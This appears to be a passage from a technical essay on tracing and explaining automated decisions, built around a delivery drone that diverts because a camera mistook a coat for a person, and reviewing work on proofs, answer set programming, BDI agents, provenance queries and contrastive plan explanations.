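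A trace can easily leave this out, because a forward reasoner that has already derived "pad A is occupied" from o17 may not record that o18 leads to the same conclusion. The trace is then an accurate record of what the reasoner did but an incomplete list of the reasons. The list of justifications includes J2 even if the reasoner never used it, so an investigator needs both the list and the trace.

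The number of justifications can also become unmanageable. With ten people near pad A, there are ten justifications and 2 + 2¹⁰ = 1,026 minimal ways to remove the conclusion. If a decision has ten conditions, and each holds for two independent reasons, the decision has 1,024 justifications. A program can stop after the first twenty, but it should mark the list as incomplete. Otherwise, an engineer may correct all twenty and not know why the conclusion remains.

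### What people make of justifications and proofs

Suppose R1 said, "A person within 30 m of a pad makes the pad occupied and switches on its warning light." Both justifications would include the whole rule, although the light has nothing to do with the conclusion. In 2008, Matthew Horridge, Bijan Parsia and Ulrike Sattler proposed *laconic* justifications, which leave out any part of a rule that the conclusion doesn't need. The laconic version of J1 would end at "occupied", so an engineer could see which half of the rule to change. But the shortened rule isn't in the rule file, so the program should link it to the original.

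A full proof adds the intermediate conclusions.

| Form | What it contains for "pad A is blocked" | What the reader still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Bare justification | Two facts, R1 with the warning light, R2 | Which part of R1 matters, and how the four statements fit together |
| Laconic justification | Two facts, R1 without the light, R2 | How the statements fit together |
| Full proof | The same statements, with "pad A is occupied" as a separate step | Very little, but there is more to read |

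Most readers can manage without the proof when there are only four statements. *In the Head of the Beholder* (Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2022) points out that logical axioms are harder to combine. "Every A has only *r*s that are Bs" doesn't imply that an A has any *r*. For example, an axiom that every alternative to pad A is a lit pad would hold even if pad A had no alternatives. A reader who sees this axiom in a justification without a proof may assume that an alternative exists, whereas a proof would have to include the statement that establishes it.

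The same researchers ran four studies, with 398 participants in total, on how people read proofs. In one, 16 students with a basic knowledge of logic worked through proofs of strange medical conclusions, such as that amputating a finger is amputating the whole hand. Each student saw a short tree, a long tree, a short text and a long text. They rated the short proofs as easier. When they ranked the formats from 1 (very easy) to 4 (very difficult), the median rank was 1.5 for short trees, 2 for short texts and for long trees, and 3.5 for long texts. Experience with logic made no detectable difference, though with only 16 students a modest effect could easily go undetected.

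Some students spotted the faulty medical axiom without reading the proof, so the later studies replaced real subjects with letters or invented words, as in "Every woal is munted only with luxis that are kakes". In a study of 101 people, scores on a 16-question test of general reasoning accounted for 30% of the variation in scores on the logic tasks. Across the series, most people preferred short trees, but their measured understanding was no better with them.

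A drone company therefore shouldn't rely on operators' opinions of a trace display. It would learn more by asking them which single fact, if false, would have kept the drone on its way to pad A. The studies also compared proofs only with other proofs, so they don't show whether a proof helps more than a justification alone.

Short proofs tend to have larger steps. *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* (2022) describes interviews in which ten people who often work with description logics, the family of logics behind OWL, compared two kinds of proof. The detailed proofs came from a reasoner called ELK, which applies a fixed set of simple rules. The "elimination proofs" remove one concept name at a time until only those in the conclusion are left. Six of the ten found the elimination proof easier to understand overall, and only one chose the ELK proof, but seven found ELK's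 individual steps easier. Some thought people would get used to the larger steps.

Counting statements is therefore a crude way to judge a proof, and *Finding Small Proofs for Description Logic Entailments* (2020) concedes that existing measures of difficulty don't capture everything either. Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues (2025), in *The Shape of EL Proofs*, use several measures to compare proofs of the same conclusions under three sets of inference rules. Four of them can be worked out for the drone's proof tree:

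- Its size is 13 lines, which matters to someone who has to read it all.
- Its depth is 4 steps, which matters to an engineer who already suspects the camera and follows only that branch.
- Its "bushiness" is 13/5 = 2.6, the average number of lines per level.
- Its cutwidth is 5, the most lines a reader must keep in mind at once, even in the best reading order.

R4 determines the cutwidth because it combines five conditions in one step. Splitting it into one rule that selects a destination and another that orders the diversion would make the tree longer, but readers would have fewer conditions to remember at once.

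Some proofs are long because they repeat the same step. For example, carrying an old observation of pad B forward second by second adds hundreds of identical steps. A display can collapse them into "recorded as clear at 60 s, no change recorded since", which also draws attention to the observation's age.

Trees can also repeat whole branches, because they copy a conclusion everywhere a rule uses it. Ivliev and colleagues give a small set of rules in which each step uses the previous conclusion twice. After 20 steps, the tree contains 2²⁰ copies of the starting fact, more than a million. A version that stores each fact once and links to it needs 82 entries. The recorder should store the linked version, and the display can expand any part the user opens.

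### Recovering the original rules after rewriting

All of this assumes that the reasoner runs the rules people wrote. To run faster, many rule engines first rewrite those rules into a different set that gives the same results. An engine might merge R1 and R2 into "A person within 30 m of a pad makes the pad blocked." The drone would still divert to pad B, but its trace would no longer contain R1, R2 or "pad A is occupied". An auditor who searched the company's logs for flights on which R2 fired would miss this one.

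Ivliev and colleagues' August 2026 paper is about converting a proof in the rewritten rules into a proof in the original ones. The most direct method is to take only the stored facts at the leaves of the proof, run the original rules on them and note which rule produces each conclusion. Its running time grows polynomially with the size of the proof, so it takes very little time for a handful of facts about a landing pad. The method also checks the engine, because if the original rules can't derive the conclusion from those facts, the rewriting was faulty.

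Merged rules allow a quicker method based on templates. A program puts the merged rule's conditions into an empty store, using made-up names (x is a person, and x is within 30 m of pad p), and runs the original rules. R1 marks p as occupied and R2 marks it as blocked, so the program saves those two steps as a template. Whenever the merged rule appears in a trace, the program replaces it with the template and fills in the actual names, here o17 and pad A.

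Ivliev and colleagues prove that templates exist for a whole set of rules exactly when the original rules can derive everything the rewritten rules can from any store, including one that already contains intermediate conclusions.

Rewriting a proof to use different rules can change the order of the whole proof. Say the drone can fly from a to b, from b to c and from c to d. One set of rules derives a route from a to d by joining any two connected stretches, while an equivalent set adds one leg at a time. To convert a proof from the first set to the second, a program has to find all the legs and put them in order, which it can't do by replacing one step at a time.

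For such cases, the paper uses formulas in monadic second-order logic, which can describe individual lines of a proof tree and sets of lines. The formulas define the lines and links of the new proof in terms of the old one. A program can evaluate them using memory that grows only with the logarithm of the tree's size. The method probably can't reverse every kind of rewriting, since that would mean several complexity classes are the same, and most researchers believe they are different.

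The conversion may return any valid proof in the original rules, so the recovered proof can contain steps that the drone's computer never carried out. Such a proof is enough for an auditor who wants to know whether the company's rules justified the diversion, but an engineer looking for a software fault also needs the raw trace.

The theory doesn't yet extend to rules with negation or with aggregates such as minimum and maximum. It allows numerical comparisons, so it covers R0 to R3, but it doesn't cover R4, because "nearest" requires negation or a minimum. The researchers were still building the method into their rule engine, Nemo, and had not measured how much time it adds on realistic rule sets.

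### When a new fact can cancel a conclusion

Negation also causes problems for justifications. In the version of R4 that ends in "not blocked", under negation as failure, the smallest set of statements from which "pad B is not blocked" follows is the empty set, because an empty store contains no people. By the usual definition, the justification for treating pad B as safe is therefore empty. The conclusion depends on what the store doesn't contain, which no subset of its contents can express.

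Answer set programming (ASP) relies heavily on this kind of negation. Its results are also hard to explain because, as *Justifying Answer Sets using Argumentation* (2014) notes, a solver returns a plain set of statements with no indication of why any of them is in it. Someone has to reconstruct the reasons afterwards.

Mota, Sridharan and Leonardis, in *Integrated Commonsense Reasoning and Deep Learning for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics*, do this for a Baxter robot that stacks objects on a table. To trace a belief, their program:

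1. finds the rules whose conclusion matches the belief;
2. fills in the variables and checks whether the answer set supports the conditions;
3. adds a branch to the proof tree for each rule that passes;
4. repeats the process for each condition, until no rule supports it further.

In one example, the robot believes at step 5 that the purple cube is below the orange one. The program traces "below" to "above", "above" to "on", and "on" to the robot putting the orange cube down at step 4.

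The published tree for this example also has a branch that runs from "below" to "above" and back to "below". An answer set never contains a belief whose only support is circular, but this belief also has non-circular support, so both branches pass the check in the second step. The program then picks at random among the available branches, so the published steps allow the answer "It is below because the other is above, because it is below." A tracing program can avoid this by never using a belief to support itself. Random choice also means that, in the variant with two people near pad A, one operator might hear about o17 and another about o18.

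The s(CASP) solver, which works backwards from a query, builds its justification tree as it searches. Arias, Carro and colleagues (2020), in *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming*, explain how it gives reasons for negative conclusions. For each set of rules that can make something true, the compiler writes *dual rules* that define when it is not true. If R1 is the only rule that makes a pad occupied, then in logical notation:

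- occupied(p) ↔ ∃x (person(x) ∧ near(x, p))
- ¬occupied(p) ↔ ∀x (¬person(x) ∨ ¬near(x, p))

The second line means that a pad is not occupied if each thing in the store is either not a person or not near the pad. A dual rule could also complete the drone's proof tree. "No nearer destination qualifies" holds if every other destination is unreachable, not recorded as clear, or no nearer than pad B. The base is unreachable and the store has no record that pad A is clear, so adding those two lines to the tree would remove the question mark.

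The solver's standard English wording also distinguishes two meanings of "not". It expresses negation as failure as "there is no evidence that" and an explicitly stated negative as "it is not the case that". If pad B has not been observed, "there is no evidence that pad B is blocked" is accurate, but "pad B is not blocked" is misleading.

Arias and colleagues tried this on a program that recommends treatments for heart failure, based on about 80 pages of rules. When it recommended an ACE inhibitor, its justification included the lack of evidence that the patient was pregnant or had a history of angioedema, a dangerous swelling. A doctor may well want to check both. The explanation tool xclingo listed the patient's diagnosis and stage of disease as reasons, but not the lack of evidence for pregnancy or angioedema.

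s(CASP) took 340 ms to answer this query without a justification, and producing one added at most 15% to that time. xclingo took almost two minutes because it worked through all 1,024 of the program's answer sets, which differed in treatments unrelated to the question. This comparison covers a single query, chosen by researchers who were presenting s(CASP), and xclingo was also explaining the unrelated treatments.

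The s(CASP) justifications aren't complete either. By default, the solver gives only one reason for a negative conclusion, even if there are several. Some of its justification trees also end in an assumption. In one example, Bob goes to the opera if he isn't at home, and stays at home if he isn't at the opera. The justification for a query about when he goes includes the line "it is assumed that Bob goes to the opera", which shows the reader where the reasoning is circular.

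All six ways of unblocking pad A were deletions, but when a conclusion depends on a missing fact, adding that fact can also remove the conclusion. *Automating UAV Flight Readiness Approval using Goal-Directed Answer Set Programming* (Varanasi, Meng and colleagues, 2022) uses this to advise people who fly model aircraft. It encodes ten safety rules from the Academy of Model Aeronautics, a US flyers' association, as 15 ASP rules. A flyer answers yes-or-no questions, and s(CASP) returns a tree for any violation. If the aircraft weighs more than 55 pounds and the flyer has no certificate for large models, the program gives both facts as the reason. It then searches for the smallest change to the answers that would remove the violation, which in this case is obtaining the certificate.

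The published code also contains a mistake that anyone who knows the safety rules would notice in a trace. The tenth rule requires flyers to use an established safety line to keep spectators away from the aircraft, but the code instead reports a violation when the flyer *does* use one. The justification tree would correctly show the safety line as the reason for the reported violation, and the program would advise the flyer to stop using it. A test with a flyer who obeys every rule would catch the error without anyone reading a tree, because the program should report no violations.

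If a decision depended on a fact being absent and the trace doesn't mention this, the omission is harder to notice, because everything in the trace is true. Rerunning the rules on only the facts in the trace won't reveal it, since a fact missing from the full store is also missing from that smaller set. Testers have to add facts instead. If adding a person near pad B cancels the diversion, and the original trace didn't mention that no one was there, the trace is incomplete.

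*Explaining Description Logic Reasoning* (Borgwardt, 2024) describes two ways to explain why a conclusion doesn't follow from an OWL ontology. A counterexample is a situation in which all the recorded statements are true but the conclusion is false. A hypothesis is a statement that would make the conclusion follow if it were added. To explain why "pad B is blocked" doesn't follow, a program could describe an empty pad as the counterexample and give "someone is standing within 30 m of pad B" as the hypothesis. The hypothesis is probably more useful to an operator, who can point a camera at the pad and check.

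Even the careful wording "there is no evidence that pad B is occupied" doesn't show whether a camera has checked the pad. The program that displays the trace should therefore add either the time of the last observation or the words "never observed" to every such line.

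## Answering why an action was chosen and others were not

A proof tree shows how the drone's rules reached the conclusion "divert to pad B". An operator who sees the drone turn away is more likely to ask about the action, usually with an alternative in mind, such as pad A or the base. To answer, a program needs a link from the conclusion to the command that followed it. It also needs some record of the options the drone didn't take, which is much easier to leave out than the link.

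### A query for the diversion

Suppose the recorder writes an entry for every diversion and uses PROV's `wasDerivedFrom` to link it to the facts and conclusions behind it. This SPARQL query, shown without the lines that declare its prefixes, retrieves the diversion and the stored facts that led to it:

```
SELECT ?to ?received ?content ?observed ?score
WHERE {
  ?d a :Diversion ;
     :decidedAt ?t ;
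     :newDestination ?to ;
     prov:wasDerivedFrom+ ?fact .
  ?fact :content ?content .
  OPTIONAL { ?d :commandReceivedAt ?received }
  OPTIONAL { ?fact :observedAt ?observed }
  OPTIONAL { ?fact :score ?score }
  FILTER (?t >= 411 && ?t <= 413)
  FILTER NOT EXISTS { ?fact prov:wasDerivedFrom ?earlier }
}
```

Names with a question mark are variables. The plus sign makes SPARQL follow one or more links, so the search goes from the diversion through "pad A is blocked" back to the camera label. The last filter removes anything derived from an earlier item, leaving only the stored facts.

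The query returns seven rows. Each gives pad B as the new destination and 412.1 s as the time when the flight controller received the command. The other columns might look like this, if a camera last viewed pad B at 60 s:

| ?content | ?observed | ?score |
|---|---|---|
| Planned destination is pad A | | |
| Camera label for o17 is "person" | 411.7 | 0.62 |
| o17 is 18 m from pad A | 411.7 | |
| Battery is at 31% | 411.9 | |
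| Flying to pad B uses 9 points | 411.9 | |
| Landing reserve is 10 points | | |
| Pad B is clear | 60 | |

Two rows deserve attention because the label has a low score and the observation of pad B was 352 s old when the drone relied on it. An engineer can also see the rules by deleting the last filter and asking for the rule that added each item. The result then also includes the four intermediate conclusions and the rules that added them, R0 to R3.

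A query can run without an error and still return a misleading result. If its author forgets the word OPTIONAL before the score, SPARQL drops every fact that has no score, and the operator sees one reason instead of seven. If the author asks for a diversion at exactly 412 s and the recorder wrote 412.03, the result is empty, just as it would be if the drone had never diverted. Developers can catch both mistakes by running each query on a test flight for which they have written down the correct rows.

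### Replaying the record

This query can't answer "Why didn't it return to base?" R3 didn't fire for the base, so the store contains no conclusion about it and no links to follow. A program can answer the question by rerunning R3 on the recorded facts and reporting the condition that failed. In this case, returning to base required 34 points and the battery had 31. Rerunning the rule is safer than writing another query that adds the charge needed for the flight to the reserve and compares the sum with the battery level, because that query would duplicate R3 and could stop matching it.

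A replay can test whether a fuller battery would have brought the drone home, as an operator might conclude from this. With the battery at 40%, the base is reachable, but pad B is probably nearer, since flying there uses 9 percentage points of charge instead of 24. If so, R4 would still have sent the drone to pad B. A program should therefore change a failed condition, rerun the rules and check whether the action changes before displaying that condition as the reason.

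"What if R0's threshold had been 0.7?" also calls for a replay:

1. Rebuild the knowledge base at 412 s, with the rule file and ontology in use at the time.
2. Run the rules unchanged and confirm that they still order the diversion. If they don't, the record or the reconstruction is faulty.
3. Delete every conclusion that a rule produced, and change the threshold in the copy to 0.7.
4. Run the rules again and compare the results.

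In the second run, R0 no longer classifies o17 as a person, so the drone keeps its original destination. The deletion in step 3 is easy to overlook, but without it the old fact "o17 is a person" stays in the store and the replay still sends the drone to pad B, which wrongly suggests that the threshold made no difference.

The same record may not be enough to answer the question for a threshold of 0.4. If the recorder keeps scores only for labels that R0 turned into facts, an object that scored 0.45 will be missing from the record. A company that may want to try lower thresholds also has to store the labels that scored below the current threshold.

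One coat mistaken for a person is also a poor reason to change the threshold. Suppose the company replays 40 stored diversions with the threshold at 0.7, and the aircraft no longer diverts in 12 of them. Of those 12, 9 were false alarms and 3 involved real people. If an unnecessary diversion counts as one unit of loss and landing near a person is 50 times as bad, the change removes 9 units of loss and adds 150.

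### Excluded, worse or never considered

"Why not?" can have three quite different answers. In the table, pads C and D are additions to the example.

| What happened to the option | Example | What the record must contain |
|---|---|---|
| A rule excluded it | The base needed 34 points and the drone had 31 | The failed condition and the values it used |
| It scored worse | Pad C was reachable and clear, but farther away than pad B | Both distances, and how the program compared them |
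| The drone never considered it | Pad D opened last week and isn't on the drone's map | The list of options the drone did consider |

Each answer suggests a different repair. A bigger battery might make the base eligible, and a different ranking might put pad C first, but neither would help with pad D until somebody updates the map. An operator might also ask why the drone didn't hover until the person left. None of the five rules includes hovering as an action, so the drone couldn't have chosen it.

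Replaying can produce a false answer about an option the drone never considered. If an engineer adds pad D to a copy of the knowledge base and R3 finds it out of reach, the program may report that the drone rejected pad D because of its battery, even though the drone never considered that pad. The company could then leave the map out of date. A program should first check the list of options and report "never considered" if pad D isn't on it.

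### Agent programs that log their own events

Some robots choose actions with a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, a program written in terms of beliefs, goals and plans. Each plan has a triggering event, a guard (a condition on the agent's beliefs and goals) and a list of steps. When an event occurs, the program finds the plans whose guards hold, picks one and works through its steps. The event and the remaining steps make up an intention, and the program can switch between several intentions.

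In *The “Why did you do that?” Button* (2019), Koeman, Dennis and colleagues added explanations to a BDI language called Gwendolen. Their software logs events such as a new intention, a guard that held, the choice of a plan and an action. To explain an action, it searches the log backwards:

1. It finds the most recent choice of a plan that contained the action, within the same intention.
2. It reports the guard that held and the event that called for the plan.
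3. If the user asks for more, it finds out where that event came from, which may be an earlier plan, a perception or one of the agent's initial goals.

The software gives every intention a number. Without the numbers, the search could link the drone's turn to a plan for photographing the parcel just because the two happened at the same time.

A dictionary written for each application translates the program's terms into English. One application is an unmanned aircraft that inspects oil rigs, choosing a path between a rig's legs according to the wind and the risk it may take. Its dictionary translates `enactRoute(route2, t2)` as "enact route2 with target t2", which is only slightly clearer than the code. The developers thought the explanations would be useful to expert operators, but the prototype had no formal evaluation.

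The log includes only guards that held, and Koeman and colleagues left "why not" questions for future work. An engineer can still recover the missing checks because each event stores enough to reconstruct the program's state. With the right version of the plans, they can retest the guard for the base and find that it fails.

When more than one plan is applicable, Gwendolen by default picks the first one in the program file. If the plans for pads B and C both qualify, the explanation for choosing pad B is that its guard held, but the guard for pad C held too. The drone went to pad B because that plan came first in the file. An engineer can discover this from the log, which contains the full set of applicable plans, but an operator who reads only the explanation can't.

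The backward search also ends at perception. In the coat example, the last reason would be that the drone perceived a person, with no score or picture. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a design that would keep more information. All of the robot's information goes to a "Central Executive", which contains the BDI agent and a component that builds explanations. Other parts may communicate directly with each other only if they send the same information to the Central Executive.

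One example is a wheeled rover that takes radiation readings in a nuclear waste store and must keep its distance from the drums. On its way from waypoint A to waypoint B, it detects an obstacle and goes to waypoint C instead. If the operator asks why, the rover could reply that there was an obstacle on the way to B and that it must not collide with obstacles. It could also show an image of the obstacle, which is the right evidence if the obstacle might be a shadow. But this answer explains only why the rover gave up on B. To find out why it chose C over some other waypoint, the operator would need a record of the other waypoints.

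An inspector could also ask why the rover *can't* go to waypoint X, even if nobody has told it to. The explanation component would send the instruction to the agent as a dry run, which would fail because X is too close to a drum. Certifiers need such answers. However, if the map is wrong and X looks acceptable, the dry run will succeed, so the design needs a dependable way to keep dry-run commands from reaching the wheels. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest testing in simulation before connecting the agent to the robot. They had not yet implemented the architecture.

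A dry run also covers only one instruction in one situation. For rules that must always hold, the same researchers point to a model checker that can examine every decision a Gwendolen program could make.

### Shorter answers to contrastive questions

When someone asks "Why X instead of Y?", the program can use the contrast to decide what to leave out of its explanation. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives an algorithm for doing this. It represents the agent as a tree in which goals branch into smaller goals and actions. The agent carries out every branch under some goals and chooses one branch under others. An explanation consists of goals, beliefs and preferences taken from the tree. The beliefs include conditions that ruled out an option, and the preferences cover options that were available but less attractive.

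In the paper's example, an agent can get coffee from a kitchen, from the office of a colleague, Ann, or from a shop. It needs a staff card for the kitchen, and it fetches its own. The full explanation has six parts, including that Ann was not in her office and that the agent preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. Explaining why it took its own card instead of a colleague's requires only two of them: its own card was available, and it preferred to use that one. Ann's absence is left out because it doesn't affect which card to take.

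To shorten the explanation, the algorithm finds the lowest goal that the two actions share and removes the goals and conditions that apply to both. It also removes the conditions for earlier actions, on the assumption that the user would have asked about those if they had been surprising. If the user names no alternative, the program combines the answers for every valid one. Valid alternatives have to be in the tree, so the method cannot explain why the robot didn't take an option that the programmer never included.

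Winikoff tested the algorithm on 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes each. The contrastive explanations hardly grew once the full explanations had more than about ten parts.

For the drone, the shorter answer can leave out the most important fact. Suppose its tree first offers a choice between landing at pad A and finding another destination, and the second branch then offers pad B or the base. If the operator asked why the drone chose pad B instead of the base, the program would report that pad B qualified and the base was out of reach. It would not mention the coat or that pad A was blocked, because those facts apply to both destinations. The operator would have to ask "Why pad B instead of pad A?" to learn about them. A display could avoid this by always showing low-scoring facts behind the action, whatever the user asked.

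Winikoff also ran a survey with two invented systems, a robot that makes pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone. Participants saw three decisions by each system, with full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. The analysis used 104 of the 161 responses. On a five-point scale, median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17. Both differences were statistically significant.

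Neither type of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who got no explanation were more confident that the system had acted correctly than people who got the full explanation.

When participants compared the two versions side by side, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the rest. One scenario where they preferred the full version resembles the delivery drone's. The search-and-rescue drone had agreed to guide a responder, but its battery was low and it flew towards a charging station. The full explanation included the low battery. The contrastive explanation was that the drone flew towards the station "instead of charging the battery because I was not at the charging station". This was true, but most people would have wanted to know why the drone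 wasn't guiding the responder. Winikoff suspects a similar mismatch in a pancake scenario and recommends letting users name the alternative themselves.

The trust results need caution. The analysis excluded 27 people because their short and long answers about trust disagreed, so it selected participants partly on what it was measuring. In two scenarios, the full explanation also described the drone as guiding a responder when it was delivering supplies, which may have put people off. More importantly, the study counts higher trust as a success because it treats the systems as trustworthy. An operator who learns about the coat should trust that diversion less. The survey didn't test whether either type of explanation helps people notice a bad decision.

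### Turning a planner's log into a graph

BDI agents record their reasons as they run, but a route planner may record only positions and collisions. *maPO*, an ontology for planning the routes of several robots at once, organises these records so that people can query them. Each robot has to cross a grid to its goal without entering a cell at the same time as another robot or swapping cells with it. A typical planner gives each robot a route, checks the routes for collisions and, if it finds one, makes one of the robots involved replan.

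A Python script converts the planner's log into RDF triples. The original and revised routes become separate items, with a PROV link from the revised route to the original. Other items describe the collision that prompted the change, the alert that triggered one robot's replanning and the strategy that robot used. SPARQL queries retrieve these items, and templates turn them into sentences about where the conflict was, which robot changed its route and how much worse the new route was. If several delivery drones shared a pad, the same approach could explain why one of them had to wait.

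In a study, 25 people compared these sentences with excerpts from the planner's log. They saw scenarios with two, three and seven robots, each planned by a different algorithm, and answered six questions about which format was clearer. They chose the generated sentences 140 times out of 149, or 94%, and gave them an average clarity rating of 4.44 out of 5.

The 94% is a preference for sentences over raw data such as lists of coordinates. It is weak evidence for the ontology's value, because a short script could have printed the same sentences straight from the log. The study also measured people's opinions but not their understanding.

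The published queries also contain mistakes that a test on known data should reveal. The query for a robot's replanning history is missing a character in the address that identifies the PROV vocabulary. On data with the correct address, it would return only the original route, as though the robot had never replanned. The query for waiting times looks for the robot only in the cell where the collision would have happened, so it would miss a robot that stops in the next cell to let another pass.

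*maPO* has classes for original and revised routes but not for routes that the planner considered and rejected. Conflict-based search, which planned the three-robot scenario, handles a collision by exploring two options, keeping one robot out of the cell or keeping the other out. To learn why robot 1 had to wait and robot 2 didn't, someone needs to see the discarded option. The ontology has a text field for why the planner chose a particular robot to replan, but the outline of the log format has no corresponding entry, and a planner trained by reinforcement learning may have no stated reason to record.

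### Comparing two complete plans

If the store contains two finished plans, a program can compare them as wholes. *Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans* (Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot asked for a drink. The robot can bring tea from the microwave, which takes 6 tasks and 27 s and has a cost of 27, or cola from the fridge, which takes 8 tasks and 59 s and has a cost of 59.

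Their ontology gives every plan these three qualities. Rules in KnowRob compare the qualities in pairs, treating lower values as better, and rank one plan above another only if it is better on all of them. The tea plan is better on all three, but cost and duration have the same values here, so they amount to one piece of evidence. If the cola plan had a lower cost but took longer, the rules would not rank either plan above the other. Users can supply a different criterion, such as one that gives cost more weight.

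An algorithm called ACXON then writes the comparison:

1. It finds pairs of plans that existed during the period in question.
2. It collects facts about them at one of three levels of detail. Level 1 covers direct relations, such as one plan being cheaper. Level 2 adds each plan's tasks and qualities, and level 3 adds facts about those, including the numerical values.
3. It deletes facts that are the same for both plans.
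4. It groups the remaining facts by topic and joins them into sentences with words such as "while" and "which".

The results are accurate but stiffly worded, as in "'cola cost' has value '59', while 'tea cost' has value '27'". A language model could make the wording more natural, but using one has its own risks.

The researchers compared ACXON with an older algorithm that describes each plan separately. They used 30 pairs of plans from three planning-competition domains and estimated how long each text would take to hear at 160 words a minute.

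| Level of detail | Facts in ACXON's text | Listening time, separate descriptions | Listening time, ACXON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 5 s | 9 s |
| 2 | 44.3 | 171 s | 101 s |
| 3 | 91.3 | 783 s | 259 s |

At level 3, ACXON cuts the average time from 13 minutes to a little over 4, which is still far too long for anyone supervising a robot. Level 1 is short enough, and Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues suggest starting there and giving more only on request. They also propose comparing only the plans' qualities, which reduces the tea and cola example from 15 facts to 7. No users took part in the evaluation, so it shows that the texts are shorter but not that they are easier to understand.

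Such a comparison can also give the wrong kind of reason. For the delivery drone, ACXON could correctly report that flying to pad B had a cost of 9 points and flying to base had a cost of 24. This would suggest that the drone chose pad B for its lower cost, when R3 had excluded the base. The program that writes the explanation should therefore check whether both plans were allowed before it compares their costs.

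ACXON can compare only plans that have been generated. In the drinks example, the researchers deliberately ran the planner twice, but a planner that stops at the first workable plan leaves nothing to compare it with. In 2021, Benjamin Krarup and colleagues described how to get a second plan by adding the user's alternative to the planning problem as a constraint and planning again. For the drone, an engineer could require a landing at the base and see what plan results, or whether the planner finds none. The result shows what the alternative would have involved, but not whether the drone had considered it.

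### Finding the change that would reopen a route

The operator of a blocked robot may care more about what to do next than about why it stopped. *Ontology-Guided Reasoning for Affordance-Based Explanations of Robot Navigation* describes a way to find a helpful change using affordances, which are actions that an object allows, such as opening a door or moving a chair. The robot first calculates the cost of its current route, which is infinite if there is no route. For each nearby object, it then simulates one possible change and plans again. The score of a change is the cost it saves, or a fixed bonus if it creates a route where there was none. The robot can then ask somebody to make the highest-scoring change, such as opening the cabinet in front of it.

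The researchers tested the method on 1,000 simulated grid worlds modelled on a library. In the 18.9% of worlds that contained a relevant object on the direct route, an average of 77.5% of the method's top two suggestions were correct, compared with 60.6% for a simpler method that considered only the objects' positions. With eight irrelevant objects added, the figures were 87.7% and 56.9%. The comparison favours the ontology method because the correct answers were changes that improved the direct route, and the method ranks changes by how much they improve the planned route.

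Because the method tries one change at a time, it fails when two objects block the only route. Moving only the chair or only the cart leaves the route blocked, so both changes score zero and the robot has no explanation. The drone would have the same problem with two people near pad A. Developers can test for this by adding a second obstacle to a case the program already explains correctly.

Another weakness is that the bonus is fixed. If opening a cabinet gives the robot a 10 m route and moving a cart gives it a 100 m route, both changes score the same.

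For the diversion at 412 s, the method might generate advice for the operator to ask the person near pad A to step back. This advice depends on the same false fact as the diversion, but it could still be useful because anyone who went to pad A to pass on the request would find the coat.

### Keeping the options that lost

To answer "why not?" reliably, the drone should store the options it considers at each decision. An entry for 412 s, with pad C added, might look like this.

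| Destination | Charge needed, with 31 points available | Recorded as clear | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pad B | 19 | Yes, at 60 s | 1.1 km | Chosen |
| Pad C | 22 | Yes, at 350 s | 1.5 km | Farther than pad B |
| Base | 34 | Not checked | 3.0 km | Out of reach |

The list answers the operator's question about the base and reveals a possible fault in R4. Pad C was only 400 m farther away, and a camera had viewed it much more recently. The rule ignores the age of an observation, so it chose a pad that nobody had checked for almost six minutes. A trace of the winning option would include the old observation but not the better alternative.

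"Not checked" appears because many programs stop testing an option at the first condition it fails. The company might then fix the charge problem and learn only on the next flight that the base was also closed. Testing every condition avoids this but takes slightly longer. Recording a choice among landing pads needs little storage, about 4 kB per decision for 40 pads at 100 bytes each.

A planner that searches through sequences of actions may discard thousands of partial plans in a second, and storing them all would be impractical. It can instead store the finished plans it compared, the limits it used to discard the rest, and whether it stopped searching early. If an engineer later generates an alternative by planning again, the explanation should label that alternative as calculated after the flight.

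Developers can test these explanations by asking why the drone didn't choose a destination that they have deliberately removed from its map. The correct answer is that the drone never considered it. If the program gives a low battery or a long distance as the reason instead, that reason is made up, and the program's other "why not" answers need checking too.

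## Putting a trace into words an operator can use

The query for the diversion returns seven stored facts, and the proof tree has 13 lines. An operator with a few seconds to decide whether to step in can't read either. A program has to pick a few of those lines and turn them into sentences, and it can introduce errors at either step even when the trace is accurate.

### The diversion at three lengths

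An alert on the operator's screen might have nine words:

> Diverting to pad B: possible person near pad A.

Without the word "possible", the alert would be false, because there was only a coat. If the operator asks for the reason, two sentences can cover the doubtful parts:

> The camera labelled an object 18 m from pad A as a person, with a score of only 0.62. Pad B was clear when a camera last viewed it, almost six minutes ago.

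An engineer needs the full account:

> Detector 2.3 scored object o17 in image 4117 (411.7 s) at 0.62 for "person" and 0.35 for "post". The "person" score was above R0's threshold of 0.5, so R0 added the fact that o17 is a person. Because o17 was 18 m (±4 m) from pad A, R1 and R2 marked the pad as occupied and blocked. Pad B was reachable under R3, since the battery had 31% and the flight needed 9 points plus a reserve of 10. The base was not reachable because it needed 34. Pad B was last observed at 60 s as "clear", and no nearer destination qualified, so R4 triggered the diversion to pad B. The flight controller received the command at 412.1 s. The system used rule file 12 and ontology 7.

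All three texts should link to the same trace entries, so that the operator can go from the alert to the reason and then to the full account. In *Impact of Explanations on Transparency in Human Robot Interaction*, short real-time explanations scored highest for transparency, and detailed explanations at a change of plan came second. A diversion is a change of plan, so the drone could reasonably offer both. But a high transparency score doesn't show that anyone would have noticed the coat.

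### Choosing what to leave out

A useful way to choose which lines of the proof tree to cut is to consider how likely each fact is to be wrong and whether correcting it would change the action. Logical necessity is less useful here because the conclusion depends on every line. The landing reserve can be cut, since it is a fixed number that nobody doubts, but the camera label is worth keeping. If the detector is calibrated, the label has a 38% chance of being wrong, and correcting it would keep the drone on its way to pad A.

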